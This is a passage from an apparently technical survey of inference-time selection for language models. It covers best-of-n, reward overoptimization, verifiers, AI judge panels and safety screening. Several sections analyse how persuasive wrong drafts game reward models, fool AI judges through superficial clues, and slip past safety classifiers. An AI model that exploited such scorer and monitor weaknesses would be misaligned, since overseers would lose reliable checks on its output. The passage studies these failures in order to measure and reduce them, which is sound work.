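Soft best-of-n has two settings to tune, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which has one. The system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, writes that many drafts and returns the top-scoring one. In theory, one distribution of answers achieves the highest average score for a given KL divergence, but sampling from it directly is impractical. If scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson matches that distribution's average score with at most 0.007 nats more divergence. Raising the score efficiently is useful only to the extent that the score tracks quality.

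In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) propose a third rule, in which the system draws many drafts, keeps the top-scoring share (say, the top quarter), and returns one of those at random. With the top quarter, no answer becomes more than about four times as likely as it was without selection, however many drafts the system writes, whereas plain best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely.

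The table compares the rules using the example in which 60% of drafts are correct and score 1, 30% are plainly wrong and score 0, and 10% are persuasive but wrong and score 2. For each rule, it shows the setting that returns a correct draft most often.

| Rule | Best setting | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random draft | none | 60% |
| Soft best-of-n, very large pool | λ = 0.55 | 63% |
| Best-of-Poisson | 2.4 drafts on average | 67% |
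| Plain best-of-n | n = 2 | 72% |
| Random pick from the top share, very large pool | top 70% | 86% |

The top-share rule does best because it discards the plainly wrong drafts and picks persuasive wrong ones no more often than their share of the remaining drafts. The share kept needs tuning as much as n does, because keeping only the top tenth would return a persuasive wrong draft every time. The ranking of the rules also depends on the example. If the persuasive drafts scored 0 like the other wrong ones, plain best-of-64 would be right almost every time, while keeping the top 70% would still be right only 86% of the time.

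### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues call the setting at which true quality peaks the *hacking threshold*. Their HedgeTune algorithm finds it from a set of answers that have both a scorer's rating and a true score:

1. Convert the scorer's ratings to quantiles, from 0 to 1.
2. For a given n, weight each answer's true score by how often best-of-n would return an answer at that quantile.
3. Find the n at which the slope of the weighted average is zero.

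The same method works for λ and μ. It needs true scores only once, during calibration.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, for any bounded measure of true quality. The theorem is too strong as stated, as a variant of the three-type example shows. In this variant, one draft in a thousand is correct and outscores even the persuasive wrong drafts, which now make up 9.9% of the total. Best-of-n is then correct 72% of the time with two drafts, 6% with 64 and 99% with 5,000. Accuracy has two turning points, so plotting the whole curve is safer than relying on an algorithm that looks for a zero slope, which could settle on the minimum.

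In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and deliberately made the scorer wrong by reversing the relation between score and quality among the highest-scoring answers. Even when they did this to only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true quality than plain best-of-n when choosing among around 50 or more answers.

A second experiment used small reward models trained on a gold model's labels, in some cases with 25% label noise. Where quality under plain selection peaked and then fell, tuning n, λ or μ kept it near the peak. Where a small model disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the small model's scores.

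### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Hedging treats every high score with the same suspicion. But a reward model is probably least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, and large pools contain more of these. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unfamiliar answers only:

1. Take the numbers that the reward model computes internally, at some middle layer, for a large set of ordinary drafts.
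2. Train a second, small network to predict those numbers from the text.
3. For each new draft, measure the squared error of the prediction. A large error suggests an unusual draft.
4. Subtract a multiple of the error from the reward, and return the draft with the highest result.

The researchers call this caution, or pessimism. They trained the small network on drafts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the candidates. Each table cell gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

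| Test | Reward alone | Familiarity alone | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty reduced the losses from large pools on all three tests. But on the two unfamiliar tests, ignoring the reward and returning the most ordinary draft worked best. The OpenAssistant reward model was evidently unreliable on those two tests, and a penalty can only partly offset unreliable scores.

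Some of the gain may come from formatting. In Yu and colleagues' example, the reward model favoured a wordy wrong solution that ignored the required answer format, and the penalty favoured a short correct one that followed it. An accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, where many questions are multiple choice, is also lower than guessing would give, which suggests that many of the selected answers lacked a final answer that the grading could recognise. If so, a simple format check might have recovered part of the loss.

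Larger predictors matched the internal numbers more closely but selected worse answers, because they also predicted unusual drafts well and so no longer flagged them. Predicting the output of an untrained random network, a standard way to detect novelty, did much less to stop the decline.

Familiarity also doesn't indicate truth when a model's usual answer is wrong. If most drafts endorse the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, the penalty will tend to fall on the drafts that correct it.

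### Pooling scorers and tempering

Another approach is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model may not score highly on the others. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that such *ensembles* reduce overoptimization. According to its title, the second study found that they do not eliminate it.

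In the earlier example of random errors, where quality and error vary equally, picking from 16 drafts gained 1.25 with one reward model and would have gained 1.77 with a perfect scorer. Averaging four reward models with independent errors raises the gain to 1.58. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging four raises it only to 1.39, and adding more models cannot raise it above 1.44. Reward models trained on the same comparisons learn the same reviewers' mistakes, so they are likely to share a good part of their error.

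Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add the base model's own probabilities to the mix. If p is the probability that the base model assigns to a draft and r its reward, the draft's weight is

exp[(α − 1) log p + βr].

Setting α = 1 gives soft best-of-n. Setting α above 1, which is called *tempering*, also favours drafts to which the base model assigns high probability. β can be negative, so that a high reward counts against a draft. The researchers fit the weights to a few hundred questions with known answers.

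They tried this on ScienceQA, a set of illustrated multiple-choice science questions, with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set. The base model alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. Combining the base model and the scorer, with weights fitted to 200 questions, generally did better than using either alone. When the scorer was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, the fitted β became negative and the system used the scorer to rule answers out.

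Scorers are rarely wrong this consistently. An ordinary reward model tends to be right on some prompts and wrong on others, and a single β cannot be positive for the first group and negative for the second.

For GSM8K, Wang and colleagues pooled four language models, scoring each draft by the average log-probability each model assigned to it. Drafts from the three weaker models generally improved more steadily with n than under plain best-of-n, including when the scores were added without weights. Drafts from the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, improved only slightly under any method. For the two weakest models, the fitted weights fell mainly on Phi-3.5-mini's score, so much of the benefit came from having a strong model check weaker ones. Phi-3.5-mini's own random drafts were right 81.5% of the time, so a developer with access to it could have used its answers instead.

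### Is plain best-of-n suboptimal?

Theorists disagree about whether these refinements are needed. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues argue that plain best-of-n is suboptimal. They assume that a reward model's squared error is small when averaged over the base model's drafts, and ask how good the selected answer is on average.

A small average scoring error can hide a large error on a rare answer. An average squared error of 0.0025 could mean an error of 0.05 on every draft, or an error of 0.5 on one draft in a hundred and none on the rest. In the second case, a pool of 300 drafts has a 95% chance of containing at least one badly scored draft. The same average also permits an error of 5 on one draft in ten thousand, which would turn up in a large enough pool. One step of the proof constructs a case in which the shortfall is at least 0.17 ×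 ε√n, where ε² is the average squared error and n is the number of drafts, so drawing four times as many drafts doubles the minimum shortfall.

Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a more complicated rule that limits how far selection moves towards answers the base model rarely gives, and proved that it avoids this problem. Sriraman and Adam Block replied in a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory that the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Block co-wrote both papers, and he and Sriraman say the results do not formally contradict each other.

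| | Audrey Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | High average quality | Beating a draft from the base model as often as possible |
| Scorer's error | Average squared gap between score and quality | How often the scorer puts two drafts in the wrong order |
| Plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n | Suboptimal, except when answers are simply right or wrong | Optimal, up to a logarithmic factor |

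Sriraman and Block point out that multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which draft wins. Developers also train reward models on comparisons, so the order of two drafts is what the training data cover. If ε is now the rate of wrong orderings, they prove that best-of-n falls short of an ideal model's win rate by at most roughly

n × ε × log(1/ε) + (a term for good answers that n drafts fail to reach).

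The first part grows with n and the second shrinks, so choosing n means balancing the two. No method that only draws and scores drafts can guarantee a balance that is better by more than the logarithmic factor. The top-share rule achieves a similar bound, which extra drafts don't worsen once the share is fixed.

Most of the difference comes from changing the aim from average quality to win rate. A rare answer with a hugely inflated score can lower average quality without limit, but it counts as only one lost comparison in the win rate.

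The dispute mostly disappears for truth, because average quality and win rate amount to the same thing when an answer is either correct or incorrect. Both papers find plain best-of-n optimal in that case, with the right n. According to Sriraman and Block, well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the complicated rule in Audrey Huang and colleagues' experiments, either on quality or by needing fewer drafts.

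Win rate is a poor measure of safety when some failures are much worse than others. A system that gives a slightly better answer 99 times and then dangerous instructions once has a 99% win rate. Average quality, with a large penalty for the dangerous answer, is a better measure in such cases, and the earlier paper's warning still applies to them. Both sides agree that plain best-of-n performs badly with too many drafts.

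### Choosing n from a labelled sample

Since no formula supplies n, the practical method is to measure the curve:

1. Take a few hundred prompts typical of the intended use, and draw a pool of, say, 64 drafts for each.
2. Score every draft and check it against ground truth.
3. Calculate the accuracy of best-of-n for every n up to 64 from the same pools.
4. Average over prompts, plot the result, and choose the smallest n whose accuracy is close to the highest.
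5. Measure accuracy at that n again on prompts that played no part in the choice.

Step 3 needs no new drafts. Rank the N drafts in a pool from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N). In a random group of n of them, the draft with rank i wins with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding this up over the correct drafts gives the accuracy for that prompt. If four drafts are wrong, correct, correct and wrong, from lowest score to highest, best-of-n is right 50% of the time with one draft, 50% with two, 25% with three and never with four. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both estimated their curves this way, with a method from the WebGPT paper.

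Checking 64 drafts for each of 200 prompts takes 12,800 judgements. Checking only the winners among the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 drafts takes at most seven judgements per prompt, but the estimates are noisier. With 200 prompts and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about three points in either case if each prompt contributes one winner. Differences in accuracy between values of n on the same prompts are usually more precise. The highest point on a noisy curve tends to be partly luck, so step 5 uses new prompts.

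The developer should also plot the curve separately for kinds of prompt that selection might affect differently, such as questions with a false premise, because an average can hide opposite effects like those Shapira and colleagues found. If the best n for false-premise questions is 1, the developer can switch selection off for those questions, provided the system can recognise them.

A new base model, reward model or mix of prompts needs a new curve. Pools of 64 drafts also provide almost no information about faults that affect one draft in ten thousand, so results from them don't justify setting n to 1,000.

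Tuning cannot make up for bad labels. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger AI judge could supply the true scores for calibration, but if the judge also favours confident answers, as the reward model does, its scores will keep rising while accuracy falls. Tests that check answers directly also have gaps.

These rules also cannot find a correct answer in a pool that has none, or distinguish between two drafts that match on all the information the rule uses. If 30% of drafts are wrong at every score, a rule that uses only the scores will return a wrong draft 30% of the time, regardless of n, λ or the share of drafts it keeps. Lowering that rate requires evidence that the scores do not contain, such as a source that confirms the claim or a test that the wrong draft fails.

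## Selecting when answers can be checked

For some tasks, a system can gather this evidence automatically, for example by running a program or checking a formal proof. Selection is most reliable on these tasks because a wrong draft that fails the check is rejected, however persuasive it is. The main risk is that a wrong draft passes. Four common verifiers differ in what passing establishes about a draft.

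| Verifier | What a pass establishes | How a wrong answer can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | It fails on an input that no test covers |
| Proof checker | The proof follows from the formal assumptions | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Majority vote | The model gives this answer more often than any other | The model's most common answer is wrong |
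| AI judge | Another language model rates the answer correct | The judge misses the error |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe an incorrect program that passed its unit tests. The task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. The program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but the tests didn't reveal the error because they contained only whole numbers.

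More tests narrow such gaps but rarely close them. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that checking a sample of cases can prove an answer wrong but can't prove it right. In its run on 20 mathematics problems, three wrong answers passed, each because the sample left out the case that would have exposed the error.

### The success formula

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a single-author preprint, derives a formula for how often verified selection succeeds. The system draws N drafts, runs the verifier on each, and returns a random one of those that pass. If none pass, it returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Three rates describe the task:

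- p is the *solve rate*, the probability that a draft is correct.
- t is the *true acceptance rate*, the share of correct drafts that pass.
- f is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong drafts that pass.

A draft is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). So a draft is accepted with total probability s = a + f(1 − p).

At least one of the N drafts passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. Among drafts that pass, a share a/s are correct. This share doesn't depend on N, because the drafts are independent and the system picks at random among those that pass. Multiplying the two gives

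P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. Suppose a model solves a task 40% of the time, and the verifier passes 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones. Then a = 0.36, s = 0.42 and the ceiling is 86%.

| Drafts (N) | Coverage | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
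|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 6% | 58% |
| 2 | 64% | 57% | 9% | 34% |
| 4 | 87% | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| 8 | 98% | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 86% | 14% | under 0.1% |

With a single draft, the verifier lowers success from 40% to 36%, because it rejects some correct drafts and has no other draft to return. Iyengar found the same effect with a real coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering single attempts through an AI judge cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

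In this model, extra drafts never lower success on a single task, whereas they can in best-of-n with a flawed reward model. But wrong answers also become more common, rising from 6% to 14%, as the system more often returns an answer. For a user who would rather get no answer than a wrong one, the last few drafts may not be worth generating.

With many drafts, the false acceptance rate f matters more than the true acceptance rate t. Halving f to 5% raises the ceiling from 86% to 92%, while raising t to 100% lifts it only to 87%. A strict verifier that rejects many correct drafts can therefore work well if drafts take little compute, since the system can keep generating them until a correct one passes.

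### Hard tasks and the number of attempts

The ceiling is much lower on hard tasks. With the same verifier and a solve rate of 5%, it falls to 32%, because there are 19 wrong drafts for every correct one and a tenth of the wrong ones pass.

A set of tasks usually mixes easy and hard ones, and drawing more drafts can then lower the share of returned answers that are correct. Suppose a model solves half the tasks 80% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. With one draft per task, most of the drafts that pass the check come from easy tasks, and 87% of the answers returned are correct. With unlimited drafts, every task gets an answer, including the hard ones, and 65% of the answers are correct.

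If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the net benefit in this example peaks at three drafts. Beyond that, the extra answers come mostly from hard tasks, where wrong answers outnumber correct ones two to one.

Stroebl and colleagues, who originated the ceiling argument, found this pattern in programming tasks. They selected programs using the ordinary unit tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then used much larger sets of hidden tests to judge whether those programs were correct. As they allowed more attempts, a growing share of the programs that passed the unit tests were wrong. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, and it fell to zero when the harm was set high enough.

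The best number of attempts was often below ten. For the Code Llama and Command models, however, the share of wrong programs rose slowly as attempts increased, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed from the others.

In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The more attempts a problem had needed before any answer passed, the more often that answer was wrong. AI judges given the same task underestimated the number of errors. The size of the effect follows from the rates above. If 4% of wrong drafts pass and only 5% of all drafts pass, about 79% of the passing drafts are wrong.

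### Weak and strong models

Stroebl and colleagues showed that resampling often cannot make a weaker, cheaper model as accurate as a stronger one. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, a larger share were wrong when a weaker model had written them. If that share is large enough, even unlimited attempts by the weaker model are less accurate than a single attempt by the stronger one, as happened when several models were compared with GPT-4o. The wrong programs that passed also followed naming and formatting instructions less well than the correct ones.

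Iyengar reports replicating the link between a model's ability and its false positive rate, but defines that rate differently. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models. Iyengar measures the share of *wrong* programs that pass, which is higher for stronger models. On HumanEval, Iyengar's rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with accuracy across 17 models was 0.97.

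A stronger model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass the check even while a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. Suppose every correct program passes. If a weak model solves 10% of tasks and 5% of its wrong programs pass, then 1,000 attempts yield 100 correct programs and 45 wrong ones that pass, so 31% of the passing programs are wrong. If a strong model solves 90% and 30% of its wrong programs pass, then 1,000 attempts yield 900 correct programs and 30 wrong ones that pass, so only 3% are wrong. The strong model's wrong programs may pass more often because they are closer to being right.

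Iyengar also refined the result for verifiers that score answers and pass those above a threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The difference disappeared, as only 9 of the 19 reward models now passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. A developer who upgrades the base model should therefore reset the threshold. Unit tests have no threshold to reset, so the only remedy is better tests.

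### Majority voting

The accuracy of majority voting can level off far below coverage. Iyengar analysed existing data with 10,000 drafts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Coverage reached 98%, but majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%.

With thousands of drafts, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each problem, so 43% accuracy means this answer is correct on about 43% of the problems.

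The 55-point gap overstates what a better verifier could realistically add. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so some of the correct answers among 10,000 drafts are probably lucky guesses or the result of faulty reasoning.

Coverage grows more slowly than the average solve rate suggests. The model solved these problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten drafts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

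Training can also reduce coverage. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model on test results. Its first-attempt success rate on CodeContests problems rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its coverage with 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Its drafts also became less varied.

### Panels of AI judges

A majority vote among AI judges, like one among human reviewers, can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a subset of MATH. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

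A panel can do worse than one judge. In Iyengar's constructed example, 40% of drafts are correct, and the judges all accept the same 90% of these and reject the other 10%. Of the wrong drafts, 60% are deceptive. Each judge accepts a deceptive draft with probability 0.75 and any other wrong draft with probability 0.05.

A single judge then passes 47% of wrong drafts (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05). A majority vote of a very large panel passes 60% of them, because it passes all the deceptive drafts and none of the other wrong ones. The panel still passes 90% of correct drafts, so the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

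In general, adding judges lowers the ceiling if it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of correct ones. Iyengar tested this by taking the majority verdict of judges picked at random from the eight.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers, nine calls relative to one | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers, nine calls relative to one | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
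| Change in success with 4 to 64 drafts | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, the extra calls used more computation and had almost no benefit. They lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling stayed at about 72%. They helped on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The fall from 56% to 50% is therefore a hypothetical case that Iyengar constructed, and the measured harm was slight.

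Researchers summarise shared errors as an effective number of independent judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges is equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Using judges from different model families or with different prompts did not remove the shared errors.

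A unanimous verdict from ten judges is much weaker evidence than it looks. Developers often require unanimity before accepting an answer without human review.

Developers can instead combine many judges and reward models into one score and return the top-scoring draft, which is another form of best-of-n. One such combined score, Weaver, selected correct answers 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the panel. On GPQA it selected correct answers only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge call.

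### Choosing a budget from a labelled pilot

Because the best choice varies so much, Iyengar proposes measuring the rates on a small sample and calculating the rest. The method, called SPLIT, works as follows:

1. Draw some drafts (typically 8 to 64) for each of a set of sample tasks. Record whether each is correct and whether the verifier passes it.
2. Estimate how the solve rate varies between tasks, how often different models fail on the same tasks, and how often the verifier repeats its mistakes when asked again.
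3. List the affordable options, such as more drafts, a second model, more judge calls or a stricter threshold. Predict the success of each with the formula, averaged over tasks.
4. Use the option with the highest prediction.

The second step matters because models often fail on the same problems. Across MATH problems, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models would have added 5 points if their failures had been independent, but it added 1.6.

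Iyengar fitted SPLIT on half of the tasks in each dataset and tested it on the other half. A version of SPLIT always came within 0.8 points of the best option in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. Asking only one judge worked on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA. Always asking nine judges lost 1.7 and 3.8 points.

Some of the comparisons make the method look better than it is. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, mainly because small budgets didn't cover even one draft, so no answer was submitted. A developer in that position would switch to a cheaper model. The 0.8-point figure also depends on choosing the right version of SPLIT for each dataset. For the coding agent, a version that assumed equal verifier accuracy on all tasks lost 2.4 points, while one that let accuracy vary lost 0.3.

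SPLIT is better at ranking options than at forecasting success rates. A simple power-law curve predicted coverage slightly better, with an average error of 2.6 points compared with 3.3 for SPLIT. For systems that return the top-scoring draft of a coding agent, the curve's error was 1.6 points and SPLIT's was 3.3. When one model was clearly the best value, always using it beat SPLIT by about half a point. The method assumes that drafts for the same task are independent and that the pilot uses the same models as the final system. When the pilot used 16 older coding agents, SPLIT badly underestimated newer ones.

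The formula also supports stopping once a draft has passed, because further drafts cannot raise the chance that the returned answer is correct. In simulations on CodeContests, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the computation budget with almost no loss of accuracy. Using the saved computation on unsolved tasks raised accuracy by about half a point.

### Selecting among written proofs

A correct final answer can rest on a faulty argument, so checking only the answer is not enough when the reasoning matters. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 expert judges grade more than 5,000 proofs by language models, mostly for school competition problems. On problems with a numerical answer, also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

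Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, so a selector has to find the errors itself.

To test selection, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then choose among them. On 60 problems for which humans had graded all eight proofs, a random proof was correct 26% of the time. Accuracy rose to 36% when the model graded each proof separately and picked one with the best grade, and to 47% when it compared proofs in pairs and ranked them by the results. In a larger set of 134 problems, ranking added 17 percentage points.

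Later work did not find that comparing proofs was consistently better than grading them separately, although comparison has a plausible advantage because the judge can look for an error where two proofs disagree. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compared pairwise tournaments with grading each proof 32 times and averaging the grades. The better method depended on the model and the dataset. One of the two datasets had only 29 problems, so a single problem changed accuracy by more than three points. Combining different judges rarely beat the best single judge.

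The judges in these studies were *generative verifiers*, language models that write out an analysis before giving a verdict. On the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% when it voted over five attempts. Two human graders agreed 90.4% of the time. Models were usually worse at judging their own proofs, which is a disadvantage when the same model writes and selects the proofs. o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs, compared with 84.8% to 87.8% for each of three other models' proofs.

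Mahdavi and colleagues showed that high accuracy on this test can come from superficial clues. They wrote a rule that rejected any proof if the problem contained the word "triangle", and accepted any other proof that contained a row of three hyphens. The rule matched the human verdict 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. It worked because models often fail at geometry and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used the hyphens to separate sections. A selector relying on such clues would be useless for choosing among one model's proofs of the same problem.

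Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 seriously flawed proofs of two difficult olympiad problems, all written by a weaker model, and it accepted seven. Giving it the correct solution or taking a vote over five judgements did not fix this. The researchers had used several selection methods to produce the proofs, so these may have been more convincing than ordinary drafts.

Seven out of 48 is a false acceptance rate of about 15%. If a model proves a hard theorem in only one draft out of 100, at most about 6% of the proofs the judge accepts would be correct, even if it accepts every correct proof.

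An alternative is to check each step separately. In Mahdavi and colleagues' test, a proof passed only if the judge approved every step. The proofs that passed were more often correct, but the method rejected so many valid proofs that overall accuracy fell. Small error rates add up over many steps, so a judge that wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps passes a valid 20-step proof only 67% of the time. This strictness may be acceptable when there are many drafts, since losing some valid proofs matters less as N grows.

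Training can improve the verifiers. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained generative verifiers on about 20,000 proofs. The labels came from unanimous verdicts by three language models, and humans audited samples of the labels. The largest verifier's accuracy on a separate set of 238 human-graded proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. Early in training, the verifiers tended to accept proofs after little analysis, and a reward based only on the verdict could reinforce this tendency. The researchers therefore adjusted how much short and long analyses counted, and withheld the reward when a second model judged the analysis incoherent.

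A judge that grades proofs better may not understand the mathematics better. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a judge on the Open Proof Corpus, it became better at grading proofs but no better at avoiding solutions with a wrong final answer. They suspect it mainly learned to recognise poor style, such as missing justifications.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof avoids these problems with judges. The model writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step against the rules of logic. Unless the checker has a bug, any proof that passes is a valid proof of the formal statement, however many drafts the system tries. If the formal statement matches the intended theorem, f is zero and the ceiling is 100%.

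The drawback is that models have been worse at writing formal proofs than ordinary ones. In Dekoninck and colleagues' 2025 comparison on university competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83%. The best openly available formal model, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved less than 19%. Seed-Prover, a private system that works in many steps, had already reached 50% that year, so the gap depends heavily on the system and the date.

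A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid for a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, which is an unsolved problem. If the formal version uses "or" where it should use "and", it follows easily from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. Contradictory assumptions are another danger, since any conclusion follows from them.

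Selecting drafts that pass a proof checker makes misstated theorems more likely if the model writes a new formal statement in each draft, because a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove also makes the draft more likely to pass. If 2% of drafts state the theorem correctly and prove it, while 3% misstate it and prove the easier version, both kinds pass. A draft selected only because it passes is then correct at most 40% of the time, however many drafts the model writes.

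Fixing the formal statement before generating any drafts removes this pressure, but a mistake in the statement would then affect every draft. Someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language still has to compare the statement with the original question, which is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

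## Selecting for safety

Safety has no equivalent of a proof checker, so developers train classifiers and reward models to score answers for potential harm, and use the scores to choose among drafts. Like scorers for truth, these models make mistakes, but the mistakes have different consequences.

Most prompts, such as a request for a soup recipe, rarely produce a harmful draft, so selection adds little safety. A small number of prompts, such as a request for help with poisoning someone, account for most of the danger, and a thousand good recipes don't make up for one set of working instructions for a poison. The system can nearly always give a safe answer by declining, but a system that declines everything is useless.

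Majority voting is little help here, because safety-related questions rarely have one fixed answer, as Qiu, Li and colleagues point out in *SAFFRON-1* (2025).

Developers have four main ways to bring safety into selection:

- Use one combined score, either from a single reward model trained on both helpfulness and safety or from a formula that subtracts points for harm.
- Keep separate scores for helpfulness and harm, so that the balance between them stays visible and adjustable.
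- Screen first and rank second. A classifier rejects drafts that look unsafe, and another scorer picks the best of the rest. If no draft passes, the system declines.
- Apply a constraint during generation, dropping unfinished drafts that are heading towards harm.

An ordinary reward model is poorly suited to screening out unacceptable answers, because its scores rank answers without showing whether any of them is acceptable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes training the model on richer data so that it can identify an acceptable answer, which lets the system stop generating answers as soon as it finds one.

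### How averages hide the hard prompts

Suppose 1% of a model's drafts are unsafe. A screen passes 10% of the unsafe drafts and 95% of the safe ones, and the system returns a random draft from those that pass. Unsafe drafts that pass make up 0.1% of all drafts, and safe ones that pass make up about 94%, so about 0.1% of the returned answers are unsafe. Generating more drafts does not change this share, for the same reason that verified selection has a precision ceiling.

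On a hard prompt, where half the drafts are unsafe, 5% of all drafts are unsafe and pass the screen, while 47.5% are safe and pass, so 9.5% of the returned answers are unsafe. The screen's accuracy is only slightly lower on the hard prompts than on the easy ones (92.5% compared with 95%), but the share of returned answers that are unsafe is about 90 times higher.

If 2% of prompts are hard and the rest are easy, about 0.3% of returned answers are unsafe, and nearly two-thirds of those come from the hard prompts. A developer who looks only at the average would miss that someone who sends nothing but hard prompts gets an unsafe answer almost one time in ten.

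As with other verifiers, the system also returns an answer more often when it has more drafts. The share of hard prompts that get an unsafe answer therefore rises from 5% with one draft to 9.5% with many.

### Ranking the drafts that pass

A system that screens drafts usually ranks those that pass instead of picking one at random. On a harmful request, many of the safe drafts are refusals, and a scorer that measures only helpfulness may well rank an unsafe draft higher because it answers the question. For the earlier example of the hard prompt, where half the drafts are unsafe, the table shows how often the returned answer is unsafe under three ways of picking from the drafts that pass.

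| Drafts | Random pick | Ranking puts unsafe drafts first | Ranking puts safe drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 20% | 2.6% |
| 16 | 9.5% | 56% | under 0.01% |
| 64 | 9.5% | 96% | under 0.01% |

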